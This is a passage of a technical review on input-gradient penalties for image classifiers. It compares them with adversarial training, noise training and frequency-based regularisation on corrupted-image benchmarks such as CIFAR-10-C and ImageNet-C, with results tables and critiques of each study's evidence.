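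Adding adversarial training to AugMix and the consistency term raised corruption accuracy slightly further, to 89.0%. Kireev and colleagues did not try adding the gradient penalty. That test would have been useful, because a weak method can still be worth using if it corrects errors that a stronger one leaves.

### The gain is mostly on noise

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Change | Adversarial training |
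|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 67.6 | +20.5 | 83.4 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 75.1 | +15.0 | 86.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.4 | 66.1 | +14.7 | 75.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.6 | 63.5 | +6.9 | 77.2 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 85.3 | +6.0 | 90.2 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 79.8 | +3.1 | 89.9 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 83.0 | +2.4 | 86.9 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 81.4 | +1.7 | 86.0 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 83.9 | +0.1 | 87.1 |
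| Snow | 82.8 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.4 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 86.9 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 78.9 | −0.2 | 82.3 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 91.9 | −1.4 | 92.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 83.1 | −5.4 | 77.5 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 68.1 | −8.3 | 63.5 |

The penalty raised average accuracy from 52.9% to 69.6% on the three noise corruptions, but only from 80.1% to 80.5% on the other twelve, because losses on fog and contrast nearly cancelled the gains on glass blur, JPEG compression and pixelation. The noise corruptions account for about nine tenths of the total improvement.

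This pattern fits the first-order theory fairly well, since the theory predicts a gain on independent pixel noise but gives no reason to expect one on fog.

Adversarial training also gained most on noise, but its average over the other twelve corruptions rose by 3.7 points to 83.8%, compared with a gain of 0.4 points for the penalty. Kireev and colleagues state that it improved every category of corruption, but their figures show a small loss for weather, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss on fog outweighs the gains on snow and frost.

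The benchmark's average gives every corruption equal weight, which may not match how often each one occurs where the model is used. The penalty would look very good for a noisy sensor. But an outdoor camera in good light produces little noise, and its images are often affected by fog, low contrast and changes in brightness. Over those three corruptions, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 86.1% to 81.0%.

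The gain also depended on severity. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.3 points at severity 1, the mildest level (from 87.6% to 87.9%), and by 7.6 points at the most severe level (from 57.9% to 65.5%). The gain was small at severity 1 because mild corruptions leave fewer errors to correct and the penalised network starts 1.7 points behind on clean images. The penalty removed about 2% of the ordinary network's errors at severity 1 and between 15% and 20% at each higher level. The method's theory concerns small changes, where the first-order expansion is accurate, but the benefit extends well beyond them, at least for noise.

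### Why the methods it approximates do better

Training on noise and adversarial training are both equivalent to a gradient penalty when the noise or perturbation is small enough. Kireev and colleagues conclude that this equivalence doesn't explain the gains from either method. If it did, a well-tuned penalty should do about as well, but they write that the penalty's impact "is limited".

With an attack radius of only 0.01, adversarial training reached 78.2%, almost exactly the penalty's average. Increasing the radius to 0.1 added 5.2 points. Most of the benefit of adversarial training therefore appeared at radii where it outperformed the penalty.

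Even at a radius of 0.01, the adversarially trained network matches the penalised network only in average accuracy. It scored 63.0% on noise, against 69.6% for the penalised network, but about 82% on the other corruptions, against 80.5%. The penalised network had some of the drawbacks of a larger radius without all of the benefits. On noise, fog and contrast, it fell between the networks trained at radii of 0.01 and 0.05, and on eight other corruptions, including pixelation, zoom blur and JPEG compression, it did worse than the network trained at 0.01.

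One possible reason is that the loss curves noticeably even within 0.1 of the training images. This curvature affects an attack but not the input gradient at the original image.

Whether the penalty squares the gradient norm could also matter. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived their equivalence for the unsquared norm. Adversarial training keeps its radius fixed, whereas the radius that corresponds to a squared penalty shrinks along with the gradient. If Kireev and colleagues squared the norm, as double backpropagation does, this could account for part of the gap. Training the same ResNet-18 with an unsquared penalty would show how much squaring affects robustness to corruptions.

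### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues explain the difference between training with noise and adversarial training by how each constrains the network's behaviour at a distance from the training image. When noise is added to every image, its typical length at the best setting is 2.77. This length is the combined effect of 3,072 independent values, so it varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Training on noisy images alone therefore almost never includes a change of length 1 or an unchanged image, and low average loss at a distance of 2.77 does not guarantee low loss at smaller distances.

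Adaptation to a single noise level has been called $\sigma$-overfitting, after the usual symbol for the standard deviation. The remedy is to add noise to only half of the images in each batch. This raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. The largest change was on blur, where accuracy rose from 75.7% to 83.3%. Blurred images contain less fine grain than clean ones, so a network trained only on noisy images may do especially badly on them.

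Training with Gaussian noise on half the images reaches 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training. This lead comes almost entirely from the test corruptions that resemble the training noise, which are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. On the other twelve corruptions, the two methods are practically tied, at 83.9% for noise training and 83.8% for adversarial training.

Overfitting was worse on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet containing every tenth class. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every image, the best standard deviation they found was 0.001, the smallest they tried, and corruption accuracy still fell slightly, from 47.5% to 46.7%. Adding noise to only half the images raised corruption accuracy to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. This network still did poorly at some noise levels below the one it had trained on. Its loss was about 1.6 times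 as high at a standard deviation of 0.2 as at 0.45.

Adversarial training showed no such overfitting. Kireev and colleagues point out that it minimises the worst loss within a ball, which includes smaller changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because their single-step attacks always move the image by the full radius, so the training perturbations all have the same length too. The radius is probably more important, as they also suggest. An image moved by 0.1 is still almost the original, so a network that handles it well is likely to handle the original too.

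A gradient penalty should also avoid this problem, since the network trains on unaltered images. But the penalty doesn't directly measure how the network behaves at a distance of 2.77, where networks trained with noise learned to handle it.

### Fog and low contrast

Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise also reduce accuracy on fog and contrast, as Ford and colleagues found in 2019 with a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10. Their adversarial training used changes of up to 8/255. For the noise, they drew a new standard deviation for each image, with a maximum of 0.1 or 0.4. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10-C.

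| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 8 points under the mildest fog, though much of that drop probably reflects its lower clean accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 32 points under the heaviest fog. Averaged over nearly all the corruptions, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and noise up to 0.1 raised it to 81.2%. These averages don't show how much worse the networks became in fog.

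Kireev and colleagues found the same trend at small radii. As the radius rose from 0 to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, accuracy on contrast fell from 76.4% to 72.3%, 63.5% and 44.0%. Accuracy on fog fell from 88.5% to 86.7%, 77.5% and 54.1%. Even the smallest radius lowered accuracy, so using a smaller radius reduces these losses but doesn't seem to remove them. The gradient penalty showed the same pattern, losing 5.4 points on fog and 8.3 on contrast.

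Flatness itself may be part of the cause, because low contrast shrinks the differences between images that a flat network relies on. If two photographs are 10 units apart, reducing both to a fifth of their contrast around the same grey leaves them 2 units apart. A network whose scores change by at most 1 per unit can then separate the photographs by at most 2, down from 10, while a steeper network can separate them by more. Another explanation concerns the spatial frequencies that fog and contrast changes affect.

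Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.2% on contrast corruption in Ford and colleagues' experiment but only 76.4% in Kireev and colleagues'. Accuracy on this corruption must therefore depend strongly on the network or how it preprocesses images, as well as on the training method.

Adversarial training can avoid the loss of accuracy on fog. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked images but normalises the two kinds separately, and uses only the settings for clean images at test time. Its accuracy was 88.2% on fog, almost the same as with ordinary training, and 82.9% across all corruptions, but its accuracy on contrast still fell to 68.6%. This method can't be applied directly to a gradient penalty, because training with the penalty already uses only clean images.

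### Larger images

Kireev and colleagues left the gradient penalty out of their ImageNet-100 comparison. Adversarial training was their strongest simple method on CIFAR-10 that didn't use a test corruption, but on ImageNet-100 it raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% with ordinary training to 48.4%. It was slightly worse than ordinary training at the two mildest severities and 2.5 points better at the most severe. The full AugMix method reached 59.3%.

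This gives little reason to expect a gradient penalty to help much on larger images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty achieved less than half of adversarial training's gain, and half of 0.9 points would be hard to tell from chance. But the ratio between the two methods could differ on ImageNet, so only a direct test would show how much the penalty helps there.

ImageNet-C stores its corrupted images as JPEG files, which complicates comparisons because compression adds artefacts to the intended corruptions. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network with Gaussian noise and tested it under the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, although a person can barely tell the two sets of images apart.

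Compression also made noise training look less harmful in fog. When the fogged images were kept in memory rather than saved as compressed files, noise training lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the published compressed files, it lowered accuracy only from 42.9% to 40.3%. Gains and losses on ImageNet-C are therefore comparable only between studies that prepared the images in the same way. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its files are uncompressed.

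### Penalties tested in 2026

Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, tested a derivative penalty on CIFAR-10-C as part of a new kind of network. Its layers use cubic polynomials with learned coefficients instead of a fixed activation function. The penalty, which they call DREG, applies to every layer:

$$L + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,\|S^{(l)}\|_F^2, \qquad S^{(l)} = \operatorname{diag}\big(\phi'(z^{(l)})\big)\,W^{(l)}\,S^{(l-1)}.$$

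Here $S^{(l)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $l$'s output with respect to the input, $W^{(l)}$ is the layer's weight matrix, $z^{(l)}$ is the result of applying the weights, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the polynomial. The network updates $S$ one layer at a time during the forward pass. The penalty covers every layer because a penalty on the final output alone would let an early layer amplify small changes that a later layer then suppresses.

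For CIFAR-10, they attached the polynomial layers to an ordinary small ResNet as its classification head, the part that turns features into class scores. The comparison network was the same ResNet with a standard head of about the same size. They trained each network three times, for 200 epochs per run.

Average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.6% on the 15 standard corruptions, and from 61.5% to 63.8% on all 19, which include four extra ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 84.0% to 84.2%. Under adversarial attacks of up to 8/255, accuracy was about one percentage point higher.

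The pattern differs from Kireev and colleagues' results. The average gain was 4.8 points on the three main noise corruptions and 1.8 on the other twelve, with small gains of 1.5 on fog and 1.3 on contrast. The experiment doesn't establish that the derivative penalty caused these gains, because the two heads also differ in their activation functions, and the comparison includes neither a polynomial head without the penalty nor a standard head with it. Martnishn and Anderson tested these combinations on MNIST, where the penalty reduced the largest input gradients with both polynomial and ReLU activations, but they did not repeat the test on corrupted images.

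It is also doubtful that the penalty acted on the pixels at all. The formula for $S$ covers the polynomial layers, which on CIFAR-10 receive features from the ResNet. If $S$ starts at the head, the penalty limits how strongly the class scores respond to the features, but not how strongly the features respond to the pixels. The comparison network's 293,009 parameters exactly match a 20-layer ResNet with the head described in the paper. About 93% of the weights would then be in the ResNet, which the penalty doesn't directly control.

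The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is. Martnishn and Anderson compared 57 pairs of accuracies, one for each corruption and training run, and obtained a p-value of about 0.00006. But the 19 accuracies from one network are not independent, because a network that handles Gaussian noise well usually handles shot and speckle noise well too. There were only three independent pairs of training runs, and clean accuracy varied by about two points between them. The gain may well be real, but three pairs are too few to justify such a small p-value.

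Both networks were also weak for this benchmark. Kireev and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 74.6% on the fifteen corruptions, twelve points more than the network with the polynomial head. A small gain at this accuracy might disappear in a larger network or with AugMix.

*The Matching Principle* reports a larger gain on ImageNet-C, using ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and a penalty that treated all input directions alike. At severity 3, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 87.2%, with improvements on noise and blur. The test covered only 100 classes. The penalised model also trained for 1.2 times as many epochs as the baseline, which may account for some of the 4.3-point gain. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs for this result.

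The paper treats adding Gaussian noise and penalising the Jacobian as two ways to apply the same penalty. But Kireev and colleagues found that, at practical noise levels, training with noise helped far more than the penalty did, mostly on noise corruptions. If the vision transformer was trained on noisy images, its gain on noise corruptions is weak evidence of what a penalty on the derivatives alone can do.

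The paper's theory doesn't close this gap. In its simplified linear model, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that treats all directions alike, with weight $c$ on each, changes the weights from $v$ to

$$w = \frac{v}{1+2\lambda c}.$$

The penalty reduces how much an unwanted change in the input moves the output. With $\lambda c = 0.5$, the movement halves and its square falls to a quarter. The paper therefore recommends this penalty as the default when nobody knows which directions will shift. But the useful signal halves too, so a linear classifier makes the same predictions as it would without the penalty, on both clean and corrupted images. The theorem shows that the output becomes steadier, but it doesn't show that accuracy improves. The paper also warns that too strong a penalty can reduce clean accuracy.

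In another experiment in the paper, on pneumonia images, the same kind of penalty raised accuracy under the worst of several shifts from 62.5% to 69.2%. Virtual adversarial training, which looks for small input changes that alter the network's prediction and trains the network to resist them, reached 81.7%. As on CIFAR-10-C, searching for damaging changes a short distance from the input worked much better than penalising the derivatives.

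## Experiments that change the gradient's direction or frequency content

The plain penalty lowers accuracy on fog and low contrast, which suggests that shrinking the gradient equally in all directions may be the wrong goal. Several groups have instead tried changing the gradient's direction without limiting its length. Some push the gradient towards low or high frequencies, meaning slow or fast variations across the image, while others make it look like the image. Researchers have tested two of the frequency methods on corrupted images, with mostly modest gains, but have tested the methods that make the gradient resemble the image only against adversarial attacks.

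### Slow and fast variations

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it rises and falls across the image. Low frequencies are gradual variations, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies are rapid ones, such as grain that differs from pixel to pixel. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. Gaussian noise alters all frequencies equally, but photographs contain little high-frequency detail, so the noise is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies.

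Suppose a row of four pixels can contain a slow wave $s = \frac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and a fast wave $f = \frac{1}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1)$. An input gradient of $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ along the row equals $4s + 2f$. Adding $0.2s$ to the pixels raises the loss by about 0.8, and adding $0.2f$ raises it by about 0.4. The squared length of the gradient is 20, whether one sums the squares of its pixel entries ($9+1+1+9$) or of its wave coefficients ($16+4$).

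The plain penalty therefore weights every frequency equally, but this doesn't make the trained network equally sensitive to all of them. In the linear example with two features, the penalty favoured the feature that differed more between the classes. Photographs differ from one another mostly in their low frequencies, so a network with a limited gradient may come to rely on those, which are the frequencies that fog and contrast changes damage.

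Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed the frequency account to explain why training with noise and adversarial training fail on fog and contrast. They added waves with an L2 norm of 4, one at a time, to CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both training methods greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

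The experiments also included networks trained with a fixed filter in front that removed either the high or the low spatial frequencies from the input image. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10-C and includes results for AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations.

| Test images | Ordinary | Fast variations removed | Slow variations removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
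| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |

Improving robustness to corruptions at one end of the frequency spectrum can reduce robustness at the other. Removing fast variations helped on noise and glass blur but hurt on fog and contrast. Removing slow variations hurt everywhere on CIFAR-10, though less on fog and contrast than on noise and blur. On ImageNet, removing slow variations raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

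The AutoAugment results show that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations, which would have overlapped with the test corruptions, and AutoAugment still improved accuracy on all but one corruption.

They also found a case that the frequency account does not predict. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They attribute this to photographs carrying so much of their information at low frequencies that a network cannot easily learn to ignore them. The average strength at each frequency also leaves out how the waves line up, which distinguishes fog from random blotches.

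### Rewarding low frequencies

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the gradient's frequencies directly, leaving the training images as they were. They call the method Jacobian frequency regularisation, although it acts on the input gradient. A training step works as follows:

1. Run the images forward, compute the loss, and go backward to the pixels to get the input gradient.
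2. Apply a Fourier transform to each colour channel of the gradient, which gives the strength of every wave in it, and average the three channels.
3. In each row and column of the resulting map, raise the strengths to powers that fall evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest, and multiply them together.
4. Add up these products to get a score $B$, and add $-\lambda \log B$ to the ordinary loss.
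5. Go backward from this sum to the weights, as in double backpropagation.

With four frequencies, the powers are 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1. A gradient with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, from slow to fast, has a product of about 10, while the reverse order gives about 0.1. Because the powers add to zero, making the gradient ten times larger leaves the product unchanged. The method therefore rewards low frequencies relative to high ones without limiting the gradient's total size.

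On CIFAR-10, a version of ResNet-18 trained this way reached 93.13% clean accuracy, compared with 93.11% after ordinary training. Its mean corruption error was 95.84, on a scale where the ordinarily trained network, rather than AlexNet, scores 100. It did better than that network on 14 of 19 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% on Gaussian noise and from 50.2% to 55.1% on glass blur, but fell from 75.10% to 73.45% on contrast.

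Nine of the fourteen gains are larger than the reported spread of either network's results, and the only loss larger than that spread is on contrast. Average accuracy over the fifteen standard corruptions rose by 1.5 points, from 72.6% to 74.1%. Kireev and colleagues' plain gradient penalty gained 3.7 points, but it reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points and reduced accuracy on fog and contrast much more than this method did. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different training runs and baselines. A plain gradient penalty would have been the most useful comparison, but neither frequency study with corruption results included one.

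Some results don't fit the frequency account well. By Chan and colleagues' measure, frost and snow are mainly low-frequency corruptions, but accuracy on them rose by 3.6 and 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100-C the pattern reversed, with an average gain of 3.5 points on the six corruptions with the lowest frequencies and 0.6 on the six with the highest. Accuracy on contrast rose from 48.9% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.6%. The two networks had different maximum learning rates, 0.1 with the frequency term and 0.2 without, so the learning rate may account for some of the improvement.

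A training step with the method took 3.8 times as long as ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (0.60 seconds compared with 0.16). The method also gave no protection against strong attacks when used alone. On CIFAR-10, attacks of up to 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, as they did for the ordinary network.

### Rewarding high frequencies instead

A negative $\lambda$ rewards high frequencies. Chan and colleagues tested this reversed version only alongside adversarial training with single-step attacks of size 8/255. Every row of the table except the last gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

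| Test images | Adversarial training, high frequencies rewarded | Adversarial training alone | Adversarial training, low frequencies rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| Impulse noise | 57.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Mean corruption error | 127.5 | 124.3 | 134.4 |

The reversed version gained 4.2 points on fog and 6.9 on contrast, but lost 6.5 on Gaussian noise and 6.8 on impulse noise. This is the trade-off the frequency account predicts. However, results on these corruptions varied by 3 to 9 points, so most of the differences are not much larger than chance variation. On CIFAR-100-C, the reversed version hardly changed accuracy on fog and contrast, and it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 4 points instead of lowering it.

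All three networks did far worse than an ordinary network, which reached 86.2% accuracy on fog and 75.1% on contrast. Rewarding high frequencies recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

The right-hand column is harder to interpret because single-step adversarial training failed for the network in the middle column, which classified 85% of images correctly under single-step attacks but almost none under fifty-step attacks. Rewarding low frequencies prevented this failure and raised accuracy under fifty-step attacks to 46.3%. The resulting network did about as well on each corruption as one trained on multi-step attacks. Its gains on noise and losses on fog may therefore come as much from successful adversarial training as from the change in frequencies.

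### Choosing which frequencies to penalise

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) develops a more flexible penalty on the gradient's spatial frequencies. It first proves that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the waves that make up the image, so training doesn't require a Fourier transform of the image itself. This is also why the numbers 4 and 2 in the four-pixel example give the slopes of the loss along the slow and fast waves.

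They then compute each frequency's share of the gradient's total power, where power is squared strength. With $P_k$ as the share at frequency $k$ and $N$ as the image width in pixels, the version that favours low frequencies minimises

$$L + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k.$$

In the four-pixel row, the fast wave has a 20% share ($4/20$). Halving the gradient reduces the plain penalty from 20 to 5 but leaves this share at 20%. Other versions favour medium or high frequencies, and a fourth spreads the gradient's power evenly over a wide range.

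Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, ImageNet networks mostly to medium ones, and networks for the SVHN house numbers to low ones. Correcting this sensitivity in a way that helps on one dataset may therefore be useless or harmful on another.

Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes and tested it on images with twelve types of corruption other than noise, all at severity 2. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages computed from the results for individual corruptions.

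| Training method | Clean | Blur (4 types) | Fog | Contrast | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 67.3 | 44.6 | 40.9 | 63.4 |
| Low frequencies favoured, λ = 1 | 83.8 | 75.5 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 68.5 |
| High frequencies favoured, λ = 0.5 | 87.3 | 67.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 66.7 |
| Even spread, λ = 0.5 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 70.5 |
| Even spread, λ = 1 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 64.4 |
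| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 53.4 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 64.3 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 57.5 |

Favouring low frequencies helped most on blur, which removes fine detail. Favouring high frequencies helped more on fog and contrast than on blur. Both results fit the frequency account. Spreading the gradient evenly gave the largest average gain, 7.1 points, although clean accuracy also rose by 3.9 points.

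The adversarially trained network lost 31 points on fog, whereas the network with the low-frequency penalty gained 2, even though adversarially trained networks are also most sensitive to low frequencies. A preference for low frequencies therefore can't be the whole reason adversarial training fails in fog. The network's small gradient may also contribute, since a flatter network separates classes less well when fog shrinks the differences between images. This would also explain why Jacobian frequency regularisation, which doesn't constrain the gradient's size, lost so little on contrast.

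At $\lambda = 0.5$, all four versions improved average accuracy on corrupted images even though they push the gradient in different directions, so some of the gain may come from a general benefit of regularisation on a small dataset. Doubling $\lambda$ for the even-spread version removed most of the gain and lowered accuracy on fog by 19 points. The study does not report how much these results vary across repeated runs.

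On smaller images, the penalty reduced clean accuracy. Favouring low frequencies lowered it from 94.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 62.5% on CIFAR-100, where fine detail seems to matter more. But the CIFAR-10 network still classified 78.3% of images correctly when a filter removed all but the lowest frequencies, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary network. This gain is large, but the test favours the penalised network because the filter removes the information that the penalty trained it not to use.

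More recent work gives some further support to the frequency account. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) uses a different regulariser, based on pixel similarity between images, which made networks rely more on low frequencies and helped most on the high-frequency corruptions of a greyscale CIFAR-10-C. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias*, a 2025 workshop paper, penalises the high-frequency part of the input gradient and reports more than double the accuracy under attack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, the paper's result is for attacks, not distribution shift, and the doubled accuracy could still be low because ordinary networks score close to zero under strong attacks.

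### Gradients that look like images

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like random noise when displayed as a picture. In adversarially trained networks, it often shows the outline of the object. Two groups asked whether training a network to have a gradient that shows this outline would make it robust.

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real training images from the classifier's input gradients. A small adaptor first converts each gradient to the range of pixel values. The classifier learns both to label images correctly and to produce gradients that the discriminator classifies as real images. This is a generative adversarial network with the classifier as the generator. The researchers also added random noise to the training images. They found that using the method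 for only the last quarter of training worked about as well as using it throughout.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Clean | 5-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 94.0 | 44.6 | 7.5 |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Image-like gradients | 93.9 | 50.0 | 15.5 |
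| Adversarial training, 7 steps | 87.3 | 55.5 | 45.9 |

Image-like gradients gave more protection than a plain size penalty in this test, but the size penalty was probably weak, because it raised clean accuracy. Penalties strong enough to resist attacks usually lower it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used a plain gradient penalty on a smaller network and reached 39.6% accuracy under attacks of the same size, though clean accuracy was only 77.7%. The random noise also contributed to the protection, since noise alone gave 7.5%.

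Accuracy with image-like gradients fell from 50.0% at five attack steps to 27.6% at ten and 15.5% at twenty, so longer attacks would probably lower it further. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks, and found all but one less robust than first reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. On MNIST, one of these attacks reduced all nine defended models to 95% accuracy or below, while Chan and colleagues reported 98.1% for their method at the same attack size, so their attacks may well have been too weak.

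Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a simpler target, the edges in the image, and evaluated it with AutoAttack. They had noticed that ordinary ImageNet networks have their largest gradients in flat areas, with a correlation of about −0.45 between gradient size and edge strength on logarithmic scales. For robust networks the correlation was about +0.56. To find out whether this alignment causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained Swin-B with a term that rewards it:

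1. Pick a class at random, favouring those that the network considers likely.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels.
3. Compute an edge map by measuring how fast the image changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, squaring both values and adding them.
4. Reward a high cosine similarity between the gradient and the edge map.

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two, so the term does not penalise the gradient's size. The network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 35.02% under attacks of up to 4/255. The ordinary network reached 84.19% and 0%, and adversarial training reached 77.20% and 56.16%. Edge alignment had about 62% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack, with similar clean accuracy. A plain penalty on the gradient's size did considerably better than edge alignment under attack, at 51.58%.

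This is good evidence that the gradient's direction matters for resisting attacks, but it doesn't completely separate direction from size, because training could have made the gradient smaller even without a penalty on its size.

Two failed variants help explain the result. Aligning the gradient of the loss instead of a class score failed because training made no progress on the alignment. Aligning only the absolute values of the gradient produced large gradients at the edges, but the network wasn't robust. Its gradient switched between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, which is a high-frequency pattern. An edge map has no negative values, so aligning the signed gradient with it discourages this switching. Smoothness may therefore have mattered as much as the edges.

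If so, the frequency account predicts that edge alignment would help on noisy images and might hurt on foggy ones. Neither study of image-like gradients tested this on common corruptions or natural shifts.

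## Strong penalties on ImageNet: robustness gained and accuracy lost

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed in 2024 that, on ImageNet, a plain penalty on the size of the input gradient can give about nine tenths of adversarial training's accuracy under attack. Most researchers had for years considered the penalty a much weaker defence. The result requires a strong penalty and a network with smooth activation functions, and the method lowers clean accuracy by about six points. The experiments used only adversarial attacks, so they provide only indirect evidence about distribution shift. They suggest that some earlier studies, including those on corruptions, may have tested the penalty on networks that limited its benefit.

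### Early results on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a dataset of letters in many typefaces. Their main attack takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For each dataset they chose the penalty strength λ that gave the best accuracy under attack while keeping at least 97% of normal accuracy on clean validation images. The penalty hardly changed clean accuracy.

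The penalised networks did well on images made to fool other networks. Adversarial training with ε = 0.3 was sometimes slightly better against perturbations up to that size, and the penalty was generally better against larger ones. Attacks aimed directly at a penalised network worked better, and the images they produced fooled all the other networks too. Some of these images had changed enough to mislead people. Eleven participants read 16.4% of the MNIST digits altered to fool a penalised network as the digit the attacker was aiming for, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network.

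Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian of the logits instead. They trained each network normally and added the penalty in a second phase, which worked slightly better than using it from the start. Their main attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. They measured robustness as the length of that change divided by the length of the image. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average ratio from 1.21% to 3.42% and clean accuracy from 88.8% to 89.2%. On CIFAR-100, the average ratio rose from 0.61% to 1.55%, but clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.2%.

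They also varied λ, which shows where the cost in accuracy begins. "Change needed" is the average DeepFool ratio, and all figures are percentages.

| λ | MNIST accuracy | MNIST change needed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 98.97 | 26.34 | 88.76 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 96.92 | 33.51 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
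| 1 | 95.24 | 33.48 | 87.82 | 4.08 |
| 2 | – | – | 86.30 | 4.83 |
| 5 | – | – | 81.46 | 4.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not reduce accuracy up to λ = 0.5. Raising λ to 2 improved robustness but lowered accuracy by about three points, and raising it to 5 made both worse. On MNIST, robustness peaked at λ = 0.1, probably because a very strong penalty shrinks the correct class's lead over the other classes as well as the network's sensitivity to its input.

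Walker and colleagues describe a related limit. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are $Jx + b$. If the penalty drives $J$ to zero there, the correct class's logit can exceed the others only through $b$, which weight decay keeps small.

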